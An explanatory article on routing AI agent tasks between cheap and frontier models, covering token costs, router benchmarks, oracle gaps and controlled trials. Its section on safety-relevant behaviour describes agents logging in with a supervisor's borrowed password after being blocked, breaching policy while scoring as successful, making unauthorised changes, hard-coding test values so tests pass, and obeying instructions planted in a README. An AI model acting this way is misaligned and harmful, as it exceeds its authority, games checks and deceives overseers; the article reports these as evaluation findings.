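# Running cheap and frontier models side by side to decide which handles an agent's tasks

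## Model tiers, routers and the ways to compare them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. It can look up records, edit files, send messages or move money, and it chooses each next action after seeing the result of the last. Companies that run agents pay a provider for the text the model reads and writes, and prices differ greatly between models. A model tier is a group of models with similar prices and capabilities. Tiers range from small, fast, cheap models to frontier models, which are the most capable on sale. Much of an agent's work is routine, so a company can save money by giving some tasks, or some steps of a task, to a cheap model and the rest to a frontier model. The rule or model that decides where each task or step goes is called a router.

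Before the company trusts a router, it has to find out where the cheap model is good enough. It can look up stored answers, run trials, or let the cheap model serve a few real customers, but these methods sometimes give different results. "Good enough" means both that the agent finishes the job and that it does nothing harmful along the way.

### The agent loop and its cost

A customer might tell a shop's customer-service agent that a jacket arrived with a torn sleeve and ask for a refund. Before each move, the agent's model reads its context. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for such agents, describes this context as holding the policy the agent must follow, the conversation so far, the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. The model then reasons and writes either a tool call or a reply. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls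 the model again. This complaint takes perhaps five turns: find the order, read the payment record, decide whether the returns policy applies, issue the refund and tell the customer. Researchers call this alternation of reasoning, action and observation a ReAct loop. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) and found that this loop was the main control structure in seven.

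The model keeps no memory between calls, so in the simplest design the program sends the whole history again at every turn. Suppose each turn adds $t$ tokens (a token is a piece of text, about four characters of English). At turn $k$ the model reads roughly $kt$ tokens, and over $n$ turns it reads

$$t + 2t + \dots + nt = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,t .$$

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) criticizes agents that re-send everything at each turn, because the amount the model reads then grows with the square of the number of turns. A 30-turn case involves almost four times as much reading as a 15-turn case.

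In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software bugs. An average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. When the same model tried the same bug four times, its most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, so one run per model is a poor guide to which model is cheaper.

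Providers reduce the cost by caching the work already done on a stretch of text and charging much less when the same model reads it again. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs and found that, under near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache. Pricing every input token at the ordinary rate would then overstate the bill about sevenfold.

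Anthropic's range shows how far apart the tiers are in late 2026. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5* pages. The cached prices for Haiku assume the full 90% discount Anthropic advertises.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (frontier) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheap), prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
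| Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheap), longer prompts | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.50 |

The gap is eightyfold on short prompts, but it can vanish when a router switches models in the middle of a task. A cache works only for the model that built it, so the new model has to read the whole context from scratch. Kumar derives that handing a full turn to the cheap model saves money on reading only if its price for new input is below the frontier model's price for cached input. At Anthropic's prices, this is true for short prompts (10 cents against 20) but not for long ones (50 cents against 20).

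Long prompts are common in some kinds of work. *TokTier* (2026) reports that the median step in one collection of agent runs carried 126,180 cached tokens and added 857 new ones. Reading that step would cost about 3.2 cents on Fable 5.2 with a full cache and 6.4 cents on Haiku 5.5 with an empty one, excluding the charge for writing to the cache. For that single step, Haiku is cheaper only if the model writes more than about 840 tokens. Switching models freely is therefore practical for a shop whose refund cases run to a few thousand tokens, but not for a team with day-long coding agents.

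### Where a router can decide

The simplest router decides once per task. It reads the complaint about the jacket, classifies it as a small refund and gives the whole case to the cheap model. For example, TRACE-Router, one of the systems Kumar surveys, picks a model when the task arrives and sends every later call to that model, which preserves the cache. The drawback is that the router decides when it has the least information. The payment record may show on the second turn that the customer paid half with a gift card and has already received a partial refund, and the cheap model then has to handle the harder case.

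A per-step router chooses a model again at every turn. AgentRouter, also in Kumar's survey, uses a small classifier to pick among four tiers. Its developers report a 72% saving, but on runs of only 4 to 12 steps. For the jacket return, the cheap model could find the order and write the closing message while the frontier model applies the returns policy. But the steps depend on one another, so if the cheap model finds the wrong order, the frontier model will apply the policy to the wrong item. *Agentic Routing* (2026), a report by the routing company TokenRhythm, argues that a router must therefore consider the state of the run as well as the customer's request, since a cheap decision at one step may force costly correction later.

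Routing by subtask type assigns each kind of work to a tier in advance. The frontier model might plan the case while the cheap model collects the customer's order history and sends back a summary. The cheap model works in its own short context, and the frontier model's cache stays valid. Existing coding agents often do something similar. Rombaut found that 10 of the 13 use more than one model, mostly to save money. Aider, for example, has a "weak model" that writes summaries and commit messages. Only Codex CLI uses another model for safety. That model scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and the program blocks calls that score above 80.

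In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, an engineer's account of splitting work across three tiers, Mane (2026) proposes that if nobody can write the acceptance check before a step runs, the step needs judgment and belongs on the frontier model. The difficult cases are steps that look mechanical but need judgment. Mane's example is an instruction to "update the config to match", which requires deciding which of two values someone intended. "Refund the jacket" has the same problem if the customer bought two.

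With escalation, a task starts on the cheap model and moves to the frontier model if there are signs of trouble. SWE-Router gives a weaker model a set number of exploratory turns on a software bug before deciding whether to escalate. In the shop, the trigger might be two errors in a row from the refund tool. The frontier model then has to read the whole case without a cache, and it inherits whatever the cheap model has already done, which may include a payment to the wrong card. Escalation also misses mistakes that produce no error, such as when the cheap model misreads the policy and confidently refunds too much.

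### The ladder of comparisons

Suppose the shop now runs everything on a frontier model and wants to know whether a cheap one could take over refunds. The least expensive evidence comes from recorded answers. Researchers run each model on a fixed set of questions, store the scores, and then test any router by looking up the score of the model it picks for each question. In a controlled trial, the shop builds a test database, invents some customers and has each model or router work through whole tasks.

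A replay scores a different model or routing rule against logs of finished cases. Kumar's study, for example, recalculates what the 600 runs would have cost under other policies. It makes no claim about whether the agents would still have fixed the bugs. Re-scoring a log cannot settle that, because the log contains tool results only for the calls the original model made. A branched run avoids this problem by copying the case and its environment at a chosen step and letting another model continue from there.

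The remaining two methods use live traffic. In a shadow run, the cheap model processes the same real requests alongside the frontier model, and the shop records the cheap model's output but doesn't use it. This allows a paired comparison of the two models. In a canary release, the cheap model handles a small share of live refunds before the shop decides whether to use it more widely.

| Comparison | Is the traffic real? | Do the model's actions have effects? | Do its choices change what happens next? |
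|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | Usually not; the questions come from test sets | No | No |
| Controlled trial | No, though designers may copy real cases | Only inside the test environment | Yes |
| Replay | Yes, if the logs come from production | No | No |
| Branched run | Up to the branch, if the original run was live | Only inside the copied environment | Yes, after the branch |
| Shadow run | Yes | No | No; the live model's actions shape the case |
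| Canary release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A shadow run has real customers, which a controlled trial lacks, but the cheap model's choices don't affect what happens next, as they would in a controlled trial. If the cheap model would have asked for a photograph of the sleeve and the live model did not, no photograph arrives, and nobody learns what the cheap model would have made of it. This hardly matters for a task that takes one answer, but it matters a great deal for a case of fifteen turns, where most of what can go wrong depends on earlier choices.

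Offline equivalence is the finding that the cheap model does as well as the frontier model on recorded or test data. It is the usual reason for moving work to a cheaper tier, but it covers only the situations in the data and the outcomes someone scored.

### Task success and safety-relevant behaviour

In the jacket example, the agent calls the refund tool, and the payment system rejects the agent's login because the amount exceeds that login's limit. The agent then finds a supervisor's password in notes left over from an earlier case, logs in as the supervisor and pays the refund. The customer has the money, the order record is correct and the closing message is polite.

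A scorer who checks only the final state of the database marks this run as a pass. Worse, an agent that stopped to ask the supervisor for approval may well fail the same check, since no refund has gone out. An escalation rule triggered by errors would not help either, because the borrowed password made the error go away.

Using the password is safety-relevant behaviour, meaning conduct that can cause harm even when the task succeeds. The term also covers destructive actions, deception, data leaks and help with misuse. Measuring it requires a separate check on how the agent reached its result. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents working from incomplete instructions, counts a run as successful only if the agent completed the task and kept to the intended restrictions.

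Two other tests are similar to the refund case. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a developer asks an agent to publish some code, the server rejects the agent's credential, and nobody authorises a fallback. The scoring rules start from the principle that "a credential is an identity, not a key". An agent commits a violation if it tries to use someone else's credential, even if the attempt fails, or installs it where a later command will pick it up, but not if it only comes across the credential. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) places the logins of 99 simulated users in a shared memory and has the agent work for one of them. The agent should act only in that user's account.

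This happens often enough to matter. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline customer-service runs in which GPT-5 had earned full marks but an automated judge had flagged a breach of procedure, and confirmed the breach in 30. In some runs, GPT-5 had offered compensation that the policy did not allow. In *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants that serve several people at once, 22% to 72% of the episodes with tools included an unauthorised tool call, depending on the system. One assistant's success rate fell from 50% to 26% when the scoring took these calls into account.

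Models also differ in how often they make changes that nobody authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found a rate of 14.4% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting only changes visible to outsiders. The rates depend on what counts as unauthorised. Across all models, the rate is 15.2% under the strictest rule and 7.6% when only changes visible to outsiders count, but the ranking of the models changes much less. A company that compared two such models only on completed tasks could judge them equivalent and miss a nearly sixfold difference in unauthorised changes.

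Mane found two other forms of the problem with inexpensive models on a local machine. In one task the only honest result was a failing test, but in 10 of 13 configurations the agent hard-coded the expected value so that the test passed. In another probe the agent obeyed a harmless instruction planted in a project's README file 16 times out of 20. An attacker can exploit the same weakness through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads to turn it against its user. These are one engineer's probes, and the 13 configurations all used a single model family. They show that a cheap model can fail in these ways, but Mane gives no frontier model's score on either probe, so they don't show that a more expensive model would do better.

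A comparison's place on the ladder determines whether it can catch a model misusing the supervisor's password. Recorded answers to test questions usually contain no password to misuse. In a replay or a shadow run, the cheap model's refund call never reaches the payment system, so the model doesn't see the rejection that leads to the misuse unless the original model also met it. A controlled trial can stage the rejection if somebody thinks to include it, and a branched run can start from a logged case where it occurred. In a canary release, the rejection can occur without staging, and the model can then misuse a real supervisor's account. The shop will notice only if it checks whose login was used for each refund.

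## Benchmarks that score routers on recorded answers

Testing a router costs little once someone has paid to run the models on the benchmark's questions. The benchmark stores the score and cost of each answer in a table with a row for each question and a column for each model, and researchers look up the entry for whichever model the router picks. The models don't have to run again, so researchers can use the same table to test any number of routers.

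*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provides an early table of this kind, with more than 405,000 recorded results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer one, with 391,645 answers from 33 models. Collecting those answers took about $2,800 in provider fees and 1,000 hours of GPU time.

### The decision rule and the cost-quality curve

Most routers begin by estimating, from the question alone, how likely each model is to answer correctly. Write $\hat p_m(x)$ for the estimated chance that model $m$ succeeds on question $x$, and $c_m(x)$ for what its answer will cost. The router picks the model with the highest value of

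$$\hat p_m(x) - \lambda\, c_m(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much success the company will give up to save a dollar. Its inverse, $1/\lambda$, is what a correct answer is worth to the company.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent a question and the frontier model 11 cents. Their estimated chances of answering correctly are 80% and 90% on an easy question, and 60% and 90% on a hard one. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents ($\lambda = 2$ per dollar), the frontier model's extra 10 percentage points on the easy question are worth 5 cents, less than the extra 10 cents it costs. Its extra 30 points on the hard question are worth 15 cents, so the router sends only that question to the frontier model. If a correct answer is worth $2, the router sends it both questions, and at 20 cents it sends neither.

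Each value of $\lambda$ therefore gives one average cost and one accuracy. Researchers repeat the lookup for many values and plot the resulting curve against the single models. Li and colleagues ran the Avengers-Pro router at 101 settings of this trade-off.

Two early routing systems appeared to save a lot of money. FrugalGPT (2023) queries models from cheapest to most expensive and stops when a scoring program rates an answer as reliable enough. RouteLLM (2024), which was trained on people's preferences between answers, chooses between one strong and one weak model before either answers. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) cites their headline results, in which FrugalGPT matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost and RouteLLM cut costs by more than half.

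### Routers against the best single model

Li and colleagues found much smaller savings when they tested ten routers on common data. GPT-5 was the best single model in their pool of 13 flagship models. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers did not beat GPT-5. FrugalGPT was among the routers that had trouble cutting costs without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose.

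The same benchmark has a second pool of 20 small open models, without prices. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, list its average scores:

| Way of choosing a model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 68.01 |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
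| Oracle | 91.64 |

Avengers, which has no neural network to train, sorts past questions into 64 clusters by similarity and sends each new question to the model that did best in the nearest cluster. More elaborate routers scored about the same, except RouterDC, which scored 61.33%, well below the best single model. Li and colleagues suspect that the good routers mostly learn broad distinctions, such as mathematics versus code, because the routers' scores are close to those from using the best model for each dataset.

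The comparison with GPT-5 uses hindsight for both the single model and the routers. Li and colleagues chose the best single model on the same data they used for scoring, which makes the baseline slightly too hard for the routers to beat. A company would have to choose its model on earlier data. But the 4% and 31.7% figures also use each router's best setting, chosen after scoring, which favors routers with many settings. The savings a company could count on in advance may therefore be smaller.

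### How chance inflates the oracle

The oracle in the table is a hypothetical router that has access to every result and picks a model that answered correctly whenever there is one. It beats the best real router by almost 20 points, but part of that gap may be impossible for any router to close.

Suppose two models each succeed on 70% of tasks, and whether they succeed is a matter of independent luck on every run. The oracle fails only if both models fail, so it scores

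$$1 - (1-0.7)(1-0.7) = 0.91 .$$

Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of solving any task, independently on every run. A router must choose a model before either answers, so no router can beat 70% on average. An oracle scores 91% because it chooses after seeing both attempts, and that accounts for the whole 21-point gap. If instead each model always solved the same 70% of tasks, and 91% of tasks were solved by at least one model, a router could in principle learn which model to pick for each task and reach 91%. A table with one recorded answer per model for each task looks the same in both cases.

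Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives a general formula for this. Let $p_m$ be the chance that model $m$ answers a given question correctly. A router's expected score is at most $\max_m p_m$, while an oracle given one independent answer from each model has an expected score of $1 - \prod_m (1-p_m)$. With ten models that each succeed 10% of the time, the router's limit is 10% and the oracle scores 65%.

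To measure this effect in practice, Chen used 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models. Chance raised the oracle's score by 0.37 points on school arithmetic, 3.54 on competition mathematics and 5.10 on graduate-level science. The inflation came entirely from questions that no model always got right but at least two sometimes did. There were 13 of these among 500 arithmetic questions and 73 among 198 science questions, so a hard benchmark exaggerates the value of routing more than an easy one. Chen's follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), tested current reasoning models and found that ideal selection scored only 1.27 points higher than the best single model.

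In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that chance explains little of the gap between the oracle and the best router. They took ten answers per question from each of nine models and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were. The oracle's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained.

This test is weaker than it looks because a majority vote hides unreliability. In the example with two 70% models, each would succeed in a clear majority of its ten attempts about 85% of the time, and the relabelled oracle would score about 98%. The gap between the oracle and a router that scores 70% would grow, even though no router could close any of it. Comparing the router with each model's actual success rate, as Chen does, avoids this problem.

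The effect of chance also depends on the models. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found that, for models with only light further training, sampling noise reproduced much of the gap. Stronger training on different datasets produced real specialists, and routers gained only where those specialists differed in performance. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that pools of models can do far more than benchmarks suggest, but also reports that naive oracles systematically overestimate what such pools can do. Its most impressive gains come from choosing among many attempts after the fact. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents at a command line, this raised the score from 40.8% to 74.2% and the cost from $2.61 to $122.89.

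### How much of the gap a router can reach

Shihab and colleagues removed random variation between runs by making the models' output deterministic. They tested eight small open models on four datasets and still found a gap of 9.7 to 30.7 points between the oracle and the best model for each dataset. Their best router closed 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap. On average it scored 71.9%, compared with 69.9% for the best fixed models and 92.0% for the oracle. They also examined eleven selection policies, correcting for the bias of choosing the best policy and evaluating it on the same sample, and could not confirm that the best one beat the best fixed model.

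Some of their gap may still be due to luck. Three of the four datasets use four-option questions, and if eight models guessed independently on such a question, at least one would be right 90% of the time. Deterministic output makes a lucky guess repeatable, but a router can't predict from the question which model will guess correctly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that every model got the same question wrong on hardly any of a set of graduate science questions in multiple-choice form, but that this did happen on some of them in free-response form. The study treats the multiple-choice gap as something a router could in principle capture, but a router can't capture any part of it that comes from guessing. Guessing does not explain the 20-point gap Shihab and colleagues found on arithmetic, where models had to produce a number.

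A router's failure doesn't prove that the question contains no useful signal. Shihab and colleagues point out that the best possible router that sees only the question would perform somewhere between the best fixed model and the oracle, and that testing particular routers doesn't reveal where.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, reports that choosing a model by task type leaves very little for a more sophisticated router to gain. Lee ran 14 recent models twice on 294 questions covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. The settings should have made the output repeatable, but 5.37% of the scores changed between runs. Claude Opus 5 got the most questions right in both runs, with 245, while an oracle that picks the best model for each question reached 274. Choosing one model for each task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions in that gap, and choosing by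 language as well recovered 2 more.

Lee's preferred lookup table, which assigns a model to each combination of task type and language, answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33. Claude Opus 5 answered 245 correctly for $7.69. But Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The questions for each task type also came from a single dataset, which makes the types easier to tell apart than they would be in a company's real requests.

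It was unclear even which single model was best. Five models took first place under ten reasonable ways of counting, and no winner led by more than 2.72 points.

Lee's results and those of Shihab and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Shihab and colleagues compared the oracle with the best model for each dataset, so their gap excludes whatever a router gains by recognising the task type. The equivalent gap for Lee is 8 questions out of 294, or 2.7 percentage points. Much of the difference probably comes from the models. Shihab and colleagues used models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which fail often and on different questions, while Lee's pool includes frontier models that mostly fail on the same ones.

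Lu and colleagues disagree with Lee more directly. They compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by only 0.22 points on average. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. They call this the routing plateau. The gap to the oracle stayed large within single domains such as mathematics, so task type does not explain it in their data. Questions that few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for more than half of the gap.

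One of the strongest methods on the plateau finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. More sophisticated routers often made different choices, but they lost about as many questions as they gained. Lu and colleagues then expanded the training data from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger text encoder and fine-tuned it. Eight trained routers improved by an average of 1.24 points. The simple method, given the same data and encoder but no fine-tuning, matched their average.

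Lu and colleagues conclude that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt before deciding. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) gives another reason to expect little from routing on the question alone. It found that commercial routers tend to respond to a question's topic and miss its difficulty. But even a router built without these faults, for a well-chosen pair of models, performed within noise of choosing between the two at random. For a company with a few well-defined kinds of work, testing which model handles each kind and keeping a list looks like a better first step than training a router.

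### Errors in the recorded scores

All these comparisons assume that the table records correctness accurately. Garg and Sagtani checked this with four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model and 206,756 scored answers. One of the four models also judged all the answers, including its own, which they list as a limitation. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, they also compared the chosen letter with the official answer.

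On general-knowledge questions, the largest model beat the smallest by 15.9 points by the judge's scores, but by 28.9 points by the official answers. The judge had marked down many of the largest model's correct answers, apparently because they were terse or unusual in form. A company that relied on the judge would therefore underestimate the largest model's advantage on these questions. On medical questions, the judge gave credit for confident, well-written answers that were wrong, which raised the difference from 40.4 points to 50.7.

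Other errors came from the test's settings. A limit on answer length cut off 65% of the general-knowledge answers, many before the model had stated its choice. The scoring program also failed to find an answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's answers but only 5.4% of the largest model's. Garg and Sagtani conclude that earlier estimates of the potential gains from routing are inflated, but their general-knowledge result shows that bad scoring can also hide a real gain.

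### Routers that collapse to one model

Bad scores also do damage when developers train routers on them. Garg and Sagtani labelled each training question with the cheapest model whose answer the judge accepted. The label was the smallest model for 79.3% of questions, and all three routers they trained learned to choose it almost every time. Replacing the question features with random numbers gave the same accuracy. On medical questions, one of these routers scored 39.2%, about the same as the smallest model alone, while the judge scored the largest model at 88.8%.

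In one case, the question was which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The router sent it to the smallest model, which answered "rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. Garg and Sagtani checked two larger models, and both answered correctly.

Routers can also send too many questions to expensive models. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) gave routers a spending limit for each question and let them choose any model within it. As the limit rose, several routers sent nearly everything to GPT-4, the strongest of the eleven models in RouterBench. The oracle, which breaks ties in favour of the cheaper model, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

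Lai and colleagues traced this to ties. On 94.7% of the RouterBench questions, at least two models did equally well but had different prices. They split each router's score for a model into the model's average and a part that depended on the question. Using only the averages, three common types of router preferred the premium model in 93% to 99% of comparisons. Using only the question-specific part, they preferred it in 46% to 49%, which is close to even. These routers had learned which model was generally strongest but little about which questions needed it.

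The two collapses go in opposite directions because the training targets differ. Garg and Sagtani's labels favoured the cheapest adequate model, while the routers Lai and colleagues studied mostly learned to predict quality, which gave them little basis for choosing the cheaper of two equally good models. Lai and colleagues' own router, EquiRouter, learns to choose the cheaper one. It matched the strongest model's quality at 5% to 22% lower cost across four benchmarks, a useful saving but far below FrugalGPT's 98%.

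Average accuracy can conceal both kinds of collapse, so a company that looks only at the average may not notice that its router sends nearly everything to one model. Counting how often the router picks each model for each kind of task would reveal this. The count matters most where a wrong answer can hurt someone, because the usual decision rule gives a question about a newborn's supplement the same weight as a trivia question.

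### Conduct missing from the table

Most of this evidence concerns single questions with a correct answer. A model answering them rarely has the chance to make an unauthorised payment or obey an instruction planted in a file, so a company can infer little from a high score about whether the model would do either.

Li and colleagues do include some agent tasks, which show that results on questions can poorly predict results on actions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the inexpensive Qwen3-235B scored 53.8% and GPT-5 47.9%. On τ²-Bench, where an agent uses tools to help simulated customers, Qwen3-235B scored 40.3% and GPT-5 70.1%. Even on agent tasks, the lookup uses one score for the whole case, so the airline runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks while breaching procedure would count as ordinary successes. A table of finished cases also cannot score a router that changes models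 partway through a case, because it has no record of the second model starting from that point.

Lee's test comes a little closer to measuring conduct. In 42 of its 294 questions, none of the available tools is relevant, and the model passes only if it calls none of them. This measures restraint, but not whether a model would respect a limit that prevented it from finishing a task. The models' answers also can't be re-examined for deception or dangerous advice, because the program kept the scores, token counts, costs and times but discarded the text.

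## Controlled trials of agents that switch between models

Unlike recorded answers, a controlled trial shows how the choice of model at one turn affects later turns. But it is expensive, because the models have to run again for every router and setting. Published trials are therefore few and often small, and many come from companies that sell routers, models or evaluation software.

### The Switchyard trial

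*How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* (Tangedipalli and Singh, 2026) describes one of the more detailed trials. Tangedipalli and Singh tested Switchyard, NVIDIA's open-source routing library, on 145 tasks from the test suite of LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The tasks include airline customer support under a written policy, investigations of system failures, and office work across messaging, issue tracking and email. Each task took 6.3 model calls on average.

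Every task began on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a cheap NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. After each turn, a small judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decided whether the agent was on track. After two bad verdicts in a row, the task moved to Claude Opus 4.8 and stayed there until the end. Tangedipalli and Singh also ran the suite on each model alone.

| Set-up | Success | Cost of one run of the suite | Cost per completed task |
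|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 | $0.092 |
| Routed | 80.0% | $3.00 | $0.026 |
| Nemotron alone | 77.7% | $0.72 | $0.006 |

Routing cost 74% less than using Opus alone, but its success rate was 6 percentage points lower, a difference of about nine tasks. In the routed runs, Nemotron handled 93% of the calls and accounted for 10.4% of the cost. Opus handled the other 7% of calls but accounted for 68.4% of the cost, and the judge accounted for the remaining 21.2%.

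The trial did not show that routing beats using the cheap model alone. The routed agent's completion rate was 2.3 points higher than Nemotron's, a difference of about three tasks, while single runs of the same set-up varied by about 2.7 points. Tangedipalli and Singh acknowledge this, and they recommend Nemotron alone for similar work when cost is the priority. Their figures are averages over several runs, which vary less than single runs, so 2.7 points is a somewhat strict threshold, but a difference of three tasks is still too small to establish a benefit.

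LangChain, which sells a product for monitoring agents, published the trial under the label "Partner". NVIDIA makes both the router, Switchyard, and the cheap model, Nemotron. NVIDIA's post on Switchyard suggests that using several models may improve accuracy as well as reduce cost, compared with sending everything to the most capable one. In this trial accuracy fell, which is unfavorable to the router, although the result was good for Nemotron.

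Routing also made costs less predictable. Over five routed runs with identical settings, the share of calls that went to Opus ranged from 4.1% to 9.1%, and the cost ranged from $2.16 to $3.61. When Opus handled every call, the cost varied by only 1.5% over three runs. A company that based its budget on a single test of its router could easily budget a third too little.

The trial did not measure safety-relevant behaviour separately. Some of the customer-support tasks require the agent to follow a policy, but the results give a single success rate for the whole suite. The judge looked for signs that the agent was off track, so it may have missed cases where the agent broke a rule to finish the job.

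### The cost of the judge and the value of a task

Tangedipalli and Singh offer a formula for deciding whether a router could save money at all. Let $E$ be the cost of doing everything on the expensive model, $C$ the cost of doing everything on the cheap one, and $J$ the cost of the judge. If the router sends a share $s$ of the turns to the cheap model, the bill is roughly

$$sC + (1-s)E + J,$$

which is less than $E$ only if

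$$s > \frac{J}{E-C}.$$

In the trial, the judge cost $0.64 per run and the price gap between the models was $10.73, so the router had to send about 6% of turns to Nemotron to break even, and it sent 93%. If the models were 50 cents apart, the break-even share with the same judge would be 128%, so routing would always lose money.

However, the formula underestimates the bill. With 93% of turns on Nemotron, it predicts $2.11, but the actual bill was $3.00. The formula assumes that the turns sent to the expensive model cost as much as average ones, but an Opus call cost 3.24 cents in the routed runs, against about 1.25 cents when Opus did everything. The tasks that escalate are probably longer than most, and Opus has to read the history without a cache after it has already grown. This made little difference here because the price gap was so large. For two models closer in price, it could turn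 an expected saving into a loss.

The formula also leaves out the value of the work. Opus cost about 7.4 cents more per task than Nemotron and succeeded 8.3 points more often. If a completed task is worth $V$ dollars, Opus is the better choice when

$$V > \frac{(11.45 - 0.72)/145}{0.860 - 0.777} \approx \frac{0.074}{0.083} \approx 0.89 .$$

Opus is therefore worth its extra cost once a completed task is worth more than about 89 cents. A shop that would otherwise pay a person to handle the case probably values it at more than that. By the same calculation, routing is a better choice than Nemotron above 68 cents and a worse choice than Opus above 97 cents. Routing is the best of the three only within that narrow range, which disappears if its three-task lead over Nemotron was luck.

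These figures depend heavily on the measured gap. If Opus were only 5 points better, the threshold would be $1.48. The figures also assume a failed task costs nothing beyond its lost value, but a rare harmful failure can cost far more than the 7 cents saved on each task.

### Whether the router picks the right tasks

A router can look useful just because it sends some work to a better model, so to show that it picks out the work that needs that model, researchers have to compare it with a random split in the same proportions. Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, made this comparison for four open-source routers, each of which picks one model for a whole task or session. They used 290 tasks from four benchmarks. They ran the models live on BFCL, which tests tool calls; τ²-Bench, which uses simulated customers; and WebArena, where agents work on copies of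 websites. For RouterBench, they looked up recorded answers.

Three of the routers sent all or nearly all requests to one tier. Aurelio, the router with the best overall success, did no better than always using the mid-priced model. The two scored the same on three benchmarks and differed by 0.3 points on the fourth. Only vLLM Semantic Router varied its choices much with the content of the request. When Kumar and Saminathan kept the share of tasks it sent to each tier but shuffled which tasks went where, they detected no loss of success.

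This result does not show that the router's choices were no better than chance. Kumar and Saminathan could establish that the router was within 5 points of chance only on WebArena, and the other benchmarks were inconclusive. The samples were too small to detect small differences. On BFCL, for example, Aurelio scored 2.2 points below another router, with an uncertainty range from 13.3 points below to 10 points above. The researchers also chose some of the settings themselves. They gave Aurelio only three example requests per tier, which partly explains why it so often fell back on its default. They did not measure unauthorised or harmful actions.

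The Switchyard trial did not test a random split, but its figures can be used to estimate how one would have performed. Sending a random 21% of tasks to Opus from the start, and the rest to Nemotron, would also have cost $3.00 per run. At the measured success rates, it would have completed about 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 80.0% for the judge and its escalation rule.

Escalation may be worth more where the cheap model is much weaker. Braintrust (2026), which sells evaluation software, compared six policies on support tickets. Policies that used only cheap models resolved about 68% to 70% of the tickets. Two escalation policies resolved about 93%, and they both resolved more tickets and cost less than always using the frontier model. But a policy that retries or escalates after a failure has to detect the failure first. That can happen immediately in a test, while a real support desk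 may learn of a wrong answer only when the customer writes back. The headline comparison covers resolved tickets and cost, so it doesn't show whether the extra attempts led to more rule-breaking.

### Reading the early turns of a run

Switchyard's judge reads turn after turn until a task escalates. SWE-Router, which fixes software bugs, decides once, after the first few turns, because the request alone may not reveal how hard the task is. A request to fix a failing login, for example, could require one changed line or three hours of searching through logs and services, according to *Model routing is an evaluation problem* (2026) by Lei, Sundaram and colleagues at Mercor, a company that builds tests for business agents.

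In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model works on a bug for one to four turns, which it spends mostly on finding the relevant files. A separate model with 7 billion parameters, trained on finished runs labelled as solved or unsolved, then reads those turns and estimates the chance that the cheap model will fix the bug. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the cheap model carries on. Otherwise Gemini 3 Pro starts again from the original bug report. It doesn't see the cheap model's work, because a strong model that reads a weaker one's reasoning tends to repeat the weaker model's mistakes.

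Son and colleagues prove that the best possible decision based on the report and the early turns is, on average, at least as good as the best one based on the report alone. The proof applies to any extra information, as long as it is free, but it doesn't show that a trained router will use the information well.

They tried two cheap models. The results below are for 500 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

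| Model | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 55.6% | $16.60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.4% | $22.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | $391.30 |

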